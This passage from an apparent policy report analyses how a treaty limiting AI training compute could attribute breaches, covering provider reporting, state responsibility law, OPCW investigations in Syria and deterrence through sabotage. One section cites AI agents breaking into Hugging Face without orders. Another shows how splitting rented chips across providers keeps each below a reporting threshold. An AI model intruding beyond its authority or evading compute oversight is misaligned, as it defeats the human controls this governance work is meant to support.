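If honest providers miss 80 per cent of breaches because they can see little, the same calculation gives 12 per cent, hardly more than the initial 10 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why the rule would be of little use if providers could not see much.

Many honest cloud providers can't see what their customers run. Baker and colleagues note that Confidential Computing is more commonly used to let customers run jobs on rented chips without revealing those jobs to the provider. Such a provider would still know how many chips the customer had rented and for how long, so it could work out the largest training run possible. It could not tell whether the customer had trained one large model or several small ones, or what those models could do.

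A careful customer could hide even the amount of compute it uses. Suppose it rents 700 H100s from each of three providers for a month. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second per chip, each provider sees about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is below the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24. The customer gets about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP in total, but no provider has reason to report it.

An agreement could deal with this by stating what a provider must be able to see. Under the system Baker and colleagues propose, organisations that own or use large amounts of compute would already have to declare it. A provider could then refuse to rent out more than a certain number of chips until the customer showed that it had filed its declaration with the verifier, and would have no excuse if it rented them out without asking. The provider would not have to read anybody's code, and the verifier could add up the declarations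 from all three contracts.

False reports are harder to deal with. A provider that had trained the model itself could blame a customer. A government that had ordered the run could wait until it finished, copy the model and then report the company, so that it looked innocent under the rule. An agreement could therefore require the reporter to give the verifier payment records and logs to check, and credit a report only if it arrived in time to stop the run. Neither requirement would expose a reporter who had forged the records well.

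Providers might also report too much. If they could be held responsible for not reporting, they would have good reason to report every large customer they had doubts about, as some banks do when they face penalties for missing money laundering. The verifier would then have many reports that didn't single out any likely violator.

The parties would also have to decide whether to treat silence as evidence of another breach or as a breach in itself. Baker and colleagues describe both options for a party that refuses to cooperate with a verifier. The other parties could presume that it is hiding a real violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal a procedural violation. Treating silence as a breach in itself, as the British traffic rule does, seems safer. The accuser would not have to guess at a party's motives, only show that it had a duty to report,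 could have seen the breach and did not report it.

### Jurisdiction duties in the MIRI draft

The treaty text by Scher and colleagues places duties on states and leaves them to control their companies. Under Article IV, a party may not conduct a training run above the limit or allow any entity within its jurisdiction to do so. A party that discovers such a run must report it to the treaty's technical body and halt it, and the run can resume only with that body's approval. Each party must also ensure that large groups of chips are in declared facilities, so the host state would be responsible for a hidden data centre no matter who built it.

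States would normally carry out such duties through their own laws. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 US law that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention and bound private companies to its rules.

The draft also treats any unauthorised AI development above the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, so a state could not defend a company by arguing that the company meant to build something harmless. The accuser would still have to show who did the work and where.

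Some of the wording leaves room for argument. A government might say that it cannot "permit" a training run it has never heard of. International judges have read the stricter-sounding "ensure" leniently. Under the law of the sea, states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies have a responsibility to ensure that the companies comply. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that this meant making the best possible efforts, and that a state which had made them was not liable for a company's breach. If the parties to an AI agreement wanted states to guarantee that companies comply, the agreement would have to say so explicitly.

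Article VIII, which restricts research, deals most directly with activities split between countries. Its fourth paragraph forbids parties to assist prohibited research, including by funding, hosting or supervising it or by providing chips. Scher and colleagues explain that they had in mind a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each state would be responsible for preventing the part that happened in its own jurisdiction, even if the rest happened elsewhere.

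The A-B-C case is almost the same, but the paragraph might not cover it. The paragraph applies to prohibited research, such as work on more efficient training methods, and a company can exceed the training limit with well-known methods. Article IV would then apply, but it concerns whoever conducts the run, so State C could argue that its provider only rented out machines. The drafters could close this gap by copying the list from Article VIII into Article IV.

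### When a company's act counts as the state's

If an agreement had no such clauses, the parties would fall back on general international law. The International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts, completed a set of articles on state responsibility in 2001. The articles are not a treaty, but Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, writes in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* (2021) that states now accept them as a statement of customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

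A state is not usually responsible for what a private company does. The table lists the main exceptions. It also includes the separate duty of due diligence, under which a state is responsible for its own carelessness.

| Rule | What an accuser must show | Example from the A-B-C case |
|---|---|---|
| ILC Article 4 | An organ of the state acted | A military laboratory in A trained the model |
| ILC Article 5 | The company had legal power to exercise governmental authority and was using it | A's law gave the company a public function, and the run was part of it |
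| ILC Article 8 | The company acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A ministry in A told the company to carry out the run |
| ILC Article 11 | The state acknowledged the act and adopted it as its own | A's president defended the run and took over the project |
| Due diligence | The state failed to take reasonable steps against a harm it knew about or should have foreseen | B received a warning about the data centre and did nothing |

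For a private developer, the dispute would mostly be about Article 8. According to the ILC's commentary, owning a company is not enough, so if A's government owned a fifth of the developer, that stake alone would not make the breach A's. International courts have disagreed about how much control a state needs to have.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) set a high standard for attribution in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and armed the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua. The Court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses American acts, because nobody had shown that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. It did find the United States responsible for its own acts, including arming and training the rebels.

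In 1999, the appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that standard as too strict for organised armed groups. It held in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, that overall control was enough. A state had overall control if it paid for and equipped a group and also helped to organise or plan its military activities, even if it had not ordered the particular act. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007, the ICJ kept to effective control because it thought the looser test stretched the link between a state and an armed group too far.

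The difference could matter for a national AI champion. Suppose A's government gives the company money and chips and sets its general goals, but does not order the forbidden run. The breach is probably not attributable to A under the effective control test, but it might be under the overall control test. However, the tribunal adopted the overall control test for groups with a military-style hierarchy, and a court might not extend it to a software company. In September 2026, American agencies alleged that the Chinese government was likely aware of distillation by Chinese firms. That allegation falls well short of both tests, though awareness counts for more under due diligence.

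### Due diligence

*Corfu Channel*, the ICJ's first case, is a precedent for holding a host state responsible when the culprit is unknown. In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters and more than 40 sailors died. The Court never established who had laid the mines. It held in 1949 that Albania must have known about them, because it kept a close watch on the channel and nobody could have laid them unnoticed. The Court found Albania responsible for failing to warn the ships and ordered it to pay about £844,000, though the two countries did not settle the debt until the 1990s.

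The Court did not presume that Albania knew about the mines simply because they were in its waters, but it allowed Britain to rely more freely on indirect evidence because Britain could not investigate on Albanian territory. The same reasoning might help an accuser who could not get into B's data centre. Showing that B must have known would be harder, though, because a lookout can see a ship laying mines, whereas a forbidden training run looks much like a permitted one from outside.

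According to Chesterman, what counts as due diligence depends on the activity, current scientific knowledge and the state's capabilities. A state that meets the standard is not responsible for accidents or the acts of rogue groups, although it must still notify states that may be affected. He doubts that notification would be enough to avert a catastrophe.

Lawyers have also questioned whether the duty covers harm done through computers, because the ILC's work on cross-border harm was mainly about physical consequences. *Treaty-Following AI*, an Institute for Law & AI article, cites the legal scholar Talita Dias, who found that most states that have stated a view think the duty applies online as well as offline.

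The general duty of due diligence would do little to enforce a compute limit without a treaty, because the duty concerns harm to other states or their rights, and a large training run may harm nobody. Once state B had accepted a limit by treaty, the other parties would have a right to its compliance and could point to a breach before anyone was harmed.

### Joint liability

The Space Liability Convention of 1972 goes further than due diligence. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage its space object does on the ground, however careful the state was. Launching states include those that launch the object or procure its launch, and those whose territory or facilities are used for it. If several states launch an object together, the victim can claim the full damages from any one of them, and that state can then recover shares from the others.

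An AI agreement could copy this for the state whose company ordered the training run, the state that hosted the chips and the state whose company owned them. Suppose a model from the A-B-C data centre caused $900 million of damage in a fourth country. The victim could claim the full amount from B without knowing what A's government had ordered or what C's provider had seen. B could then try to recover $300 million each from A and C, or more if it could show they were more at fault. The three governments would have to argue about their shares among themselves, so B would have a good reason to find the evidence.

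General law is less favorable to the victim. The ILC's Article 47 allows an injured state to hold each of several states responsible for the same wrongful act, but in the A-B-C case the three states may each have failed in a different way.

The Space Liability Convention has had only one formal claim. A Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor broke up over northern Canada in 1978 and scattered radioactive debris. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million to settle. Nobody disputed whose satellite it was. Rocket launches are few and easy to see, whereas data centres run jobs all day. A victim of an AI model might be unable to show which model harmed it or where that model came from. The convention also compensates for damage, which a forbidden training run may not cause for years, if ever. An AI agreement would therefore need a fixed penalty for such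 a run as well as a rule about compensation.

### When an AI agent acts without orders

The rules on state responsibility developed around human decisions, but an AI agent may do something nobody told it to do, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A state's responsibility for such an act depends first on whether a government or a private company was using the agent.

A government would probably have to answer for its own AI agents. Under the ILC's Article 7, a state is responsible for its organs, and for entities to which it has given public authority, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Chesterman thinks the ILC's articles cover AI systems that government agencies and their contractors use, including systems that go beyond what anyone intended. *Treaty-Following AI* reaches a similar conclusion, but notes that the ILC's commentary requires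 some action or omission by a human being, and that some lawyers conclude an AI system cannot act for a state under current law. The paper responds that people still deploy, configure and instruct an agent, which may be enough human involvement.

Article 8 is more contentious. Chesterman finds the necessary level of control unclear and the article less suited to truly autonomous systems. *Treaty-Following AI* takes nearly the opposite view. It relies on the Tallinn Manual, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, in which effective control can include the ability to order an operation to stop. A government can threaten to stop paying a disobedient militia, but it can halt an AI agent at once by cutting off its chips. The argument is persuasive for agents that a government runs itself, but it would attribute too much to host states. B can cut the power to any data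 centre on its territory, and that ability can't make everything a private company does there B's own act.

Another question is whether an unintended act can be a breach. Russell Buchan, a professor of international law at the University of Reading, considers this for the United Nations Charter's ban on force in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026). He separates attribution, which establishes that the conduct was the state's, from causation, which establishes that the conduct produced the harm. Most writers on the subject also require an intention to use force, but Buchan does not. He would hold a state responsible if, for example, its defensive software malfunctioned and attacked computers in another country.

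One of Buchan's examples is the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by American pilots using an outdated map. China called it a violation of international law "whether deliberate or not". Buchan concedes that neither China nor the states that supported it specifically cited the ban on force, which weakens the example. He also relies on recent statements by Australia and New Zealand that refer to effects that are "intended or reasonably expected". He thinks the causation requirement keeps the rule from being too harsh, because a state would not be responsible for harm that no reasonable state would have foreseen.

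A compute limit avoids much of this dispute because it does not depend on anyone's intentions. A training run that passed 10^24 FLOP would exceed the MIRI limit whether an engineer started it or an agent did so on its own initiative.

The bigger gap concerns private companies' agents, which are not part of any state. The host state would owe due diligence, but it might have been unable to foresee what the agent would do. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that a treaty could make each party responsible for any breach by an AI agent operating from its territory, which it acknowledges would be stricter than the general law. This rule could also place responsibility on the government that knew least about the agent's instructions. If a company from state A ran an agent on chips rented in state B, the agent would arguably be operating from B.

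Chesterman proposes that states require the conduct of every AI system to remain traceable to an entity with a presence in at least one state. That would give investigators someone to question, but anyone secretly running a copy of an open-weight model would be unlikely to comply.

### Objections to fixing responsibility in advance

Rules that make the host state answerable could be hard on poor countries. B may have attracted the data centre with cheap electricity, and its regulator may have only a handful of staff. Due diligence requires less of less capable states. But if an agreement required too little of them, developers who wanted to avoid scrutiny would move their work there. The Seabed Disputes Chamber warned of the same danger in seabed mining, where it called such countries "sponsoring States of convenience". It held that rich and poor states generally had the same duties.

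International inspectors could take over some of the work. The MIRI draft would have them monitor declared data centres continuously, so B would not need many experts of its own there, though it would still have to look for hidden sites. Joint liability would entitle B to recover money from A and C, but a small country might struggle to collect it from a large one. Baker and colleagues also mention using export controls and energy policy to keep AI chips in cooperative states. That would spare weak states the burden by keeping the data centres out, but those states might well prefer to host the data centres and accept the burden.

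States may also refuse to join. Chesterman observes that stricter international laws tend to attract fewer states, and Baker and colleagues think an agreement needs commitments from every state that hosts large-scale compute. Any host that stayed out could misuse its chips or rent them to someone else.

To encourage states to join, Scher and colleagues would give parties a presumption of approval when they buy AI chips and apply a presumption of denial to sales to other states. This should appeal to countries that import their chips, but it gives less leverage over China, which is building its own supply chain. States do sometimes accept strict liability. About a hundred, including the United States, Russia and China, have joined the Space Liability Convention. They may have found it easier to accept because launches were rare and governments controlled them. It is less clear that the United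 States would agree to pay for damage caused by American cloud providers' customers.

The last objection is that B's carelessness does not make it guilty of the breach. If B is held liable for failing to notice a training run, the developer that carried it out may keep the model and remain unidentified. A rival could even route a forbidden run through B to get B into trouble. A finding of carelessness may also bring the victim little. In *Bosnian Genocide*, the ICJ held that Serbia had not itself committed the genocide at Srebrenica but had broken its duty to try to prevent it. The court awarded no compensation for that failure, because nobody had shown that Serbia could have averted the killings.

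Supporters can reply that the penalty should match the failure. B might lose permission to install new chips until it had fixed its inspections, and the provider might lose its licence to rent out large groups of chips. Any countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a state may take to make a violator stop) would have to be proportionate to B's own breach, not the developer's. B and the provider could avoid the penalty by reporting in time, which would also give investigators the records they need to find the developer.

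## Who decides who is guilty: an international body or each state

Before anyone can penalise state B, somebody has to decide that B failed in its duty. The parties could let an international body decide and agree to respect its findings, or each government could reach its own conclusion from its own evidence and act on it. Past arms control agreements have used both methods, and the MIRI draft is meant to combine them.

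### The case for an independent finding

Supporters of an international body distrust accusing states, which may want sanctions on a rival or an excuse to leave the agreement. Even an honest accuser may have to keep its evidence secret to protect its sources. Other governments would then have to take its word, and many would hesitate because the United States was wrong about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion.

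An international body can give every party the same account of the facts and explain how it reached its conclusions. This is especially valuable to states without spy satellites or large intelligence services. In the A-B-C case, B might be such a state. If A and C both blamed B, an independent investigation might be B's only way to show that they were wrong.

### Challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the best-known procedure for getting independent investigators into a suspected site. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) regularly inspects facilities that states have declared. Any party may also request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any place on another party's territory where it suspects a breach. The suspected state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can stop the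 inspection only if 31 of them vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. The accusing and accused states may not vote.

The host state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land. Within 36 hours of landing, they must be able to reach the edge of the site, where they can check vehicles leaving it. The host can negotiate what they may see inside, but it has to let them in within 108 hours of their arrival. It may cover equipment or lock away papers that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, as long as it makes every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. The inspectors report what they found, and the Council considers whether the host broke the convention. The Council also considers whether the accusing state abused its right to request an inspection, in which case that state may have to pay some of the costs.

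No government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Governments have preferred to raise doubts privately, because an accuser is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The threat of an inspection may have deterred some breaches, though nobody can show that it did. It is also not known whether a major power would open a secret military site within five days.

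### Naming the culprit in Syria

A challenge inspection can show that a site contains something forbidden. In Syria, investigators had the harder task of finding out who had used chemical weapons during a civil war. Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. When reports of chlorine attacks followed, the OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission to establish whether anyone had used chemicals as weapons, but its mandate did not include identifying who had.

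In August 2015, the UN Security Council unanimously created the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Its investigators blamed Syrian forces for four attacks, including one with sarin on the town of Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for two with sulphur mustard. But the Mechanism needed the Security Council to renew its mandate, and Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed a renewal on 24 October 2017, two days before the Khan Shaykhun report came out. The Mechanism closed after Russia vetoed two more renewals in November.

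In June 2018, governments that wanted the investigations to continue took the matter to a forum without a veto, the Conference of the States Parties, where every OPCW member has one vote and a two-thirds majority can decide. The Conference voted 82 to 24 to instruct the OPCW's own staff to identify the perpetrators, and a new Investigation and Identification Team began work in June 2019. According to its first report (OPCW, 2020), the team concentrated on attacks about which the Joint Investigative Mechanism had not reached a conclusion.

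The team can name individuals, groups and governments that were directly or indirectly involved in an attack. According to OPCW (2026), the team cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence, assign criminal guilt or make a final finding that a state broke the convention. Courts and the OPCW's member states make those decisions. The team needs "reasonable grounds" for its conclusions, a standard that UN commissions of inquiry also use and that is lower than a criminal court's.

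Its fifth report, on a chlorine attack at Kafr Zeita in October 2016, shows how much such a team can establish. Investigators measured the remains of a gas cylinder that the OPCW had kept since April 2017. They used laboratory analyses of samples to test whether somebody could have staged the scene. They also collected 53 witness statements and reviewed more than 15,600 files. The team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter under the control of the Tiger Forces, a Syrian unit, had flown from Hama airbase and dropped the cylinder. It also identified the unit's commander, whose name is withheld from the public version.

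The team has produced five reports on seven attacks:

| Report | Attack | Who the team held responsible | Time since the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Ltamenah, March 2017 (three attacks) | Syrian air force | 3 years |
| April 2021 | Saraqib, February 2018 | Syrian air force | 3 years 2 months |
| January 2023 | Douma, April 2018 | Syrian air force | 4 years 9 months |
| February 2024 | Marea, September 2015 | Islamic State | 8 years 5 months |
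| January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, October 2016 | Syrian air force | 9 years 3 months |

These delays would be disastrous in a dispute about a training run that takes a month. They are not entirely typical, since the team did not exist until 2019 and for years could not enter Syria. Bashar al-Assad's government refused to deal with it. In a statement to the OPCW, Syria (2023) called the team illegitimate, said its mandate had no basis in the convention, and accused it of serving a few hostile states. Syria first cooperated in the Kafr Zeita case, after Assad had fled.

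The findings had some effect. The report on Ltamenah was the first in which the OPCW's staff formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons, according to The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. In April 2021, shortly after the second report, the member states suspended Syria's voting rights, a sanction they had never imposed before. They restored those rights in July 2026 to reward the new government's cooperation, according to Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). The European Union has imposed sanctions on officials and scientists linked to Assad's chemical weapons, and said after the Kafr Zeita report that it might go further, according to The Brussels Times' *OPCW implicates Syrian air force as EU condemns chemical weapon attacks* (2026). But Russia had blocked attempts in the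 Security Council to refer Syria to the International Criminal Court, as Rudaw noted. When the Douma report appeared, the head of the OPCW (2023) said it was "up to the international community to take action". Suspended voting rights are a light penalty for a chemical attack on a town, and Assad's government survived the first three reports that blamed it.

Later discoveries supported the investigators. In May 2026, with the new government's help, OPCW inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions. Some of the bombs matched those used at Ltamenah and Khan Shaykhun, according to Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*. Russia's delegate still told the Security Council that the OPCW had long ago compromised itself and was rushing to assign blame, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s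 Chemical Weapons*. Most governments had accepted the team's conclusions years earlier. An independent finding can persuade undecided states, but probably not the accused or its closest ally.

The discovery also showed how much inspectors can miss when the host deceives them. Syria originally declared 26 chemical weapons locations, and the OPCW now has reason to believe there were about 100 more. Of 26 problems its staff raised about Syria's declaration since 2014, 19 were still unresolved in August 2026, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

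### A consortium without governments

Governments often obstructed the Syrian investigations, and one response is to leave governments out of attribution. *Stateless Attribution* (Davis, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2017), a RAND report that Microsoft sponsored, proposes this for cyberattacks. It recommends a permanent consortium of 20 to 40 experts from technology companies, universities and research institutes around the world. At a victim's request, a team of usually fewer than ten people would investigate a major attack. Other members would look for weaknesses in the team's conclusions, and the consortium would then publish its evidence, its finding and how confident it was. The consortium would have no role in punishing anyone.

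Davis and colleagues give three reasons for excluding states from the consortium. Governments often rely on evidence they won't publish, they make accusations for political purposes, and they would try to steer the consortium away from cases that might expose their own hacking. Leaving states out would also allow the consortium to start without a treaty. Its authority would come from its reputation, which it would have to build case by case.

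Private investigators have shown that they can do some of the work of attribution. In 2013, the American security company Mandiant linked the theft of data from at least 141 organisations to a unit of the Chinese military, and published more than 3,000 technical clues. China denied the accusation, and the head of another security company argued that Mandiant had not properly ruled out other culprits. Eichensehr, in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, finds that companies and researchers often attribute attacks faster and in more detail than governments do. She also warns that a central institution would take a long time to get started. Since independent groups already check one another's work, it isn't obvious that a consortium would do better, though it could at least get them to use the same methods and the same terms for confidence.

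For AI misuse, such as an attack by a copied model, a consortium might work much as Davis and colleagues envisage. It would be less useful for investigating a forbidden training run, because the evidence is inside data centres that only their owners or host states can open, and there may be no victim to invite investigators in. Its members could also have a stake in the result. Davis and colleagues list Microsoft and Huawei among the companies that might provide experts, but Microsoft rents out AI chips and Huawei makes them, so either could be a witness or even a suspect. Davis and colleagues also admit that some cases can't be solved without government intelligence, in which case the consortium would say so and leave the accusation to governments.

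### The case for each state judging for itself

Governments acted in Syria before international investigators had assigned blame. The United States launched airstrikes after both the Khan Shaykhun and the Douma attacks (Flatoff, 2026, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*). It struck three days after the first attack and, with Britain and France, a week after the second. The Joint Investigative Mechanism took more than six months to blame Syria for Khan Shaykhun, and the OPCW's team took almost five years to blame it for Douma. In both cases, the investigators eventually agreed with the governments that had acted.

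Supporters of national judgement think that great powers would behave the same way over AI, with more at stake. If the United States believed that China was a month from a decisive military advantage, it would not wait for a ruling from an institution in which China had a vote, and China would not wait if the positions were reversed. A rule requiring them to wait might only stop them from joining. They also would not give an international body their best evidence, since its staff could include the other side's spies. Only states can stop another state that ignores a finding, so they will want to be sure of the facts themselves.

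Nuclear arms control allowed for this attitude. Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union monitored each other instead of creating an international inspectorate. Each used its "national technical means", a deliberately vague term for satellites, signals intelligence and other remote collection. They promised not to interfere with each other's means or deliberately conceal activities from them. Each government decided for itself whether the other had complied. This made satellite reconnaissance, which the Soviet Union had once condemned as spying, an accepted part of keeping the peace.

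Letting each state judge breaches from its own intelligence works better for missiles than for AI chips. Satellites can count missile silos, which take years to build and have few other purposes. They can also find a large data centre, but they can't show what the chips inside are doing. To learn that, governments would need intercepted messages, stolen files or informants, which are more intrusive to obtain and harder to show to others. Most states also have little intelligence capability of this kind, so they would have to choose which great power to believe.

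### Countermeasures and the cost of a mistake

International law allows a state to act, within limits, on its own finding that another state has breached an agreement. Under the ILC's articles on state responsibility, a state injured by a breach may take countermeasures to make the responsible state comply. A party to an AI agreement might, for example, suspend a treaty duty to sell chips to the violator, or interrupt its training run with a limited cyber operation. The ILC treats a breach of a disarmament treaty as affecting every other party, so every other party to a compute limit could probably claim to be injured.

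Under the articles, the injured state must first call on the other to stop. It must also announce its countermeasures and offer to negotiate, though it can act at once if its rights would otherwise be lost. Countermeasures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible, and they must end when the other state complies. They cannot involve the use of force, so bombing a data centre could never be a lawful countermeasure. A state that bombed one would have to claim self-defence, which the UN Charter permits "if an armed attack occurs", and it would be hard to argue that training a model is an armed attack.

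Countermeasures are also lawful only against a state that is responsible for a breach. According to the ILC's commentary, a state that acts on its own assessment does so at its own risk, and may itself be responsible for a wrongful act if that assessment is wrong. There is no exception for honest mistakes. If state A sabotaged a data centre in state B over a training run that never happened, A would have broken the law and would owe B compensation, and B could take countermeasures against A. The same would be true if the run had taken place but B was not legally responsible for it.

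This should make governments careful, but a court may take years to decide whether the finding was right, if it ever hears the case. In 1987 and 1988, the United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in the Persian Gulf after a missile hit one ship and a mine hit another. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that the United States had not proved that Iran was responsible for either. But it rejected Iran's claim for compensation on other grounds, so the United States paid nothing. A great power that expects this sort of outcome has little to fear legally from acting at its own risk.

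Many sanctions avoid this problem. If no treaty obliges a state to sell chips to B, it can stop selling them at any time and for any reason. Lawyers call such unfriendly but lawful acts retorsion. A government with weak evidence would be wise to start with retorsion.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The paper that relies most on national judgement is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten every other state's survival. If it succeeded, it could dominate them, and if it lost control of the system, everyone could die. Its rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it got that far, and because every state would expect this, no state would make an all-out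 attempt. They call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and believe it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Under MAIM, a state would begin by spying on its rival's project. It could then use hackers or insiders to covertly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could launch open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies, and eventually bomb them. MAIM doesn't need a treaty or a verifier, but it also has no agreed rule to break, so a state would attack because a project looked dangerous to it.

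That makes the quality of its intelligence critical. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, raised this objection in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Governments would probably watch for signs such as chip purchases and new data centres, but these are poor indicators of how close a developer is to superintelligence. DeepSeek, for example, surprised many observers by building strong models with relatively little computing power. A state might therefore miss a dangerous project, or mistake a harmless one for a bid for supremacy and attack it, which could start a conflict between nuclear powers.

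Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered critics of MAIM in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), defending it largely by comparison with the alternatives. They argue that governments will fear one another's projects and have ways of sabotaging them whether or not anyone approves, so it is better to make the threat predictable. *Superintelligence Strategy* had already proposed that states tell one another what would provoke them and how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war. It also proposed that states build large data centres away from cities, and suggested that they could let AI systems inspect one another's data centres and report only whether a forbidden project was under way.

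These proposals would help, but the last one also supports much of the other side's argument. If rivals need trusted inspections to avoid attacking each other by mistake, they are no longer relying on their own intelligence alone, and they have to agree on who builds the inspection system and what counts as forbidden.

Covert sabotage creates another attribution problem, this time for the victim. Big training runs fail for many innocent reasons, such as faulty chips and software bugs. A developer whose run collapsed might suspect sabotage when there was none, or blame the wrong country. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, is a precedent. Investigators at several security companies worked out what it did, but the United States and Israel, which reportedly made it, have never officially admitted it. A saboteur would want secrecy because it makes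 retaliation less likely. But deterrence requires the victim to understand who acted and why, and a state that thinks its engineers made a mistake will start the training run again.

### How the MIRI draft combines the two

Scher and colleagues' treaty would rely on both an international body and national judgement. Its technical body would coordinate inspections, but under Article X the United States and China would also each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence services. The technical body would have to give both countries everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Other parties would have no such right. Scher and colleagues think neither great power would accept anyone else's assurance that the other was complying.

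Article X takes its rules on national technical means from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, including the promises not to interfere or conceal. These rules may not transfer easily to AI. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders, defines national technical means to include "cyber" collection. If the same definition applied here, a company that found foreign spyware in its servers and removed it might be accused of interfering with verification. The promise not to interfere covers only collection that is consistent with international law, but states disagree about when hacking for intelligence is lawful.

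The article also protects whistleblowers. Parties would have to offer them and their families asylum, and contracts that forbade them to speak would be void. Punishing a whistleblower would itself be a breach, which the other parties might be able to prove even if the original accusation remained in doubt.

The draft adapts the challenge inspection for suspected sites. Any party could request one, and the coalition's Executive Council would consider the evidence. If the Council approved, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host and the requesting state would both have to approve the inspectors. No party would have to accept more than 20 inspections a year unless the Council changed the limit.

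A day's notice is probably short enough that inspectors would still find a hidden data centre. Ten thousand H100s fill more than a thousand heavy servers, and nobody could move them past officials at the gate unseen. But a day is ample time to wipe the records of who used them, so inspectors might prove that the site was illegal without being able to name the customer. The limit of 20 inspections also means inspectors would need to know where to look. If a country had 200 suspicious buildings and one of them held forbidden chips, 20 random inspections would have a one in ten chance of finding it. Declared data centres would not count towards the limit, because they would already be under continuous monitoring.

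Article XI deals with disputes that an exchange of letters might resolve. A party with a concern notifies the other, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, compared with ten under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the Executive Council can examine the case and decide whether there was a breach. It could then order additional monitoring, make the violator give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend stronger action. Scher and colleagues hope that the process will be fast enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they act alone, but they set no deadline for the Council to rule.

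Even five days could be too long. At the 50 per cent utilisation assumed earlier, 10,000 hidden H100s would pass the limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2.3 days, before the accused state had to explain anything. An immediate inspection could still catch the chips in use. With 1,000 H100s, the run would take 23 days and would be only about a quarter finished if inspectors arrived on the sixth day.

If a party could not wait, Article XII would allow it to take what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI facilities. The party needs "credible evidence" that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to, but not the Council's permission. Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council should come first unless there is an emergency. The action must be necessary and proportionate, and must stop once the danger has passed.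 The party must publish what it is attacking, why, and under what conditions it would stop, but it does not have to publish its evidence or say who it believes is responsible.

The draft is in effect a version of MAIM with rules. It goes beyond the law of countermeasures by permitting force, and it tries to prevent escalation by having all parties agree beforehand not to retaliate against measured Protective Actions. That promise would be hardest to keep when it mattered most, after an attack based on a false report. A state that had lost a data centre this way would probably say that the evidence had not been credible and that its promise therefore did not apply. States outside the treaty would not have made the promise, and the treaty could not take away their rights under the UN Charter.

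### Who could block an inspection

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. A challenge inspection would need their consensus, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues modelled their procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its voting rule. In the related draft on the book's website, the council would instead consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states.

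| | Chemical Weapons Convention | If Anyone Builds It | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to approve an inspection | None, but 31 of 41 members can stop it | 8 of 15 | All members, at first the United States and China |
| Could the suspected state block it alone? | No, it may not vote | No | Yes, if it is on the council |
| Latest time for access | 108 hours after the inspectors land | 24 hours after the inspection is called | 24 hours after the inspection is called |

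The same problem affects the rest of the process. The Council needs consensus for all "proactive" decisions. The draft does not define "proactive", but the term would presumably cover a finding that somebody broke the treaty. China could then block a finding against itself. The Council also reviews Protective Actions after the event, so if the United States bombed the wrong data centre, it could block a finding that the attack was unjustified. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. Adding members would not help, because each new member would get a veto too.

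For other countries, the Council would be an outside judge, but the United States and China would have to agree before inspectors could enter a third state, and each might protect its friends. In the A-B-C case, if B were an American ally, the United States might be as reluctant to approve an inspection there as Russia was to let the Joint Investigative Mechanism continue in Syria.

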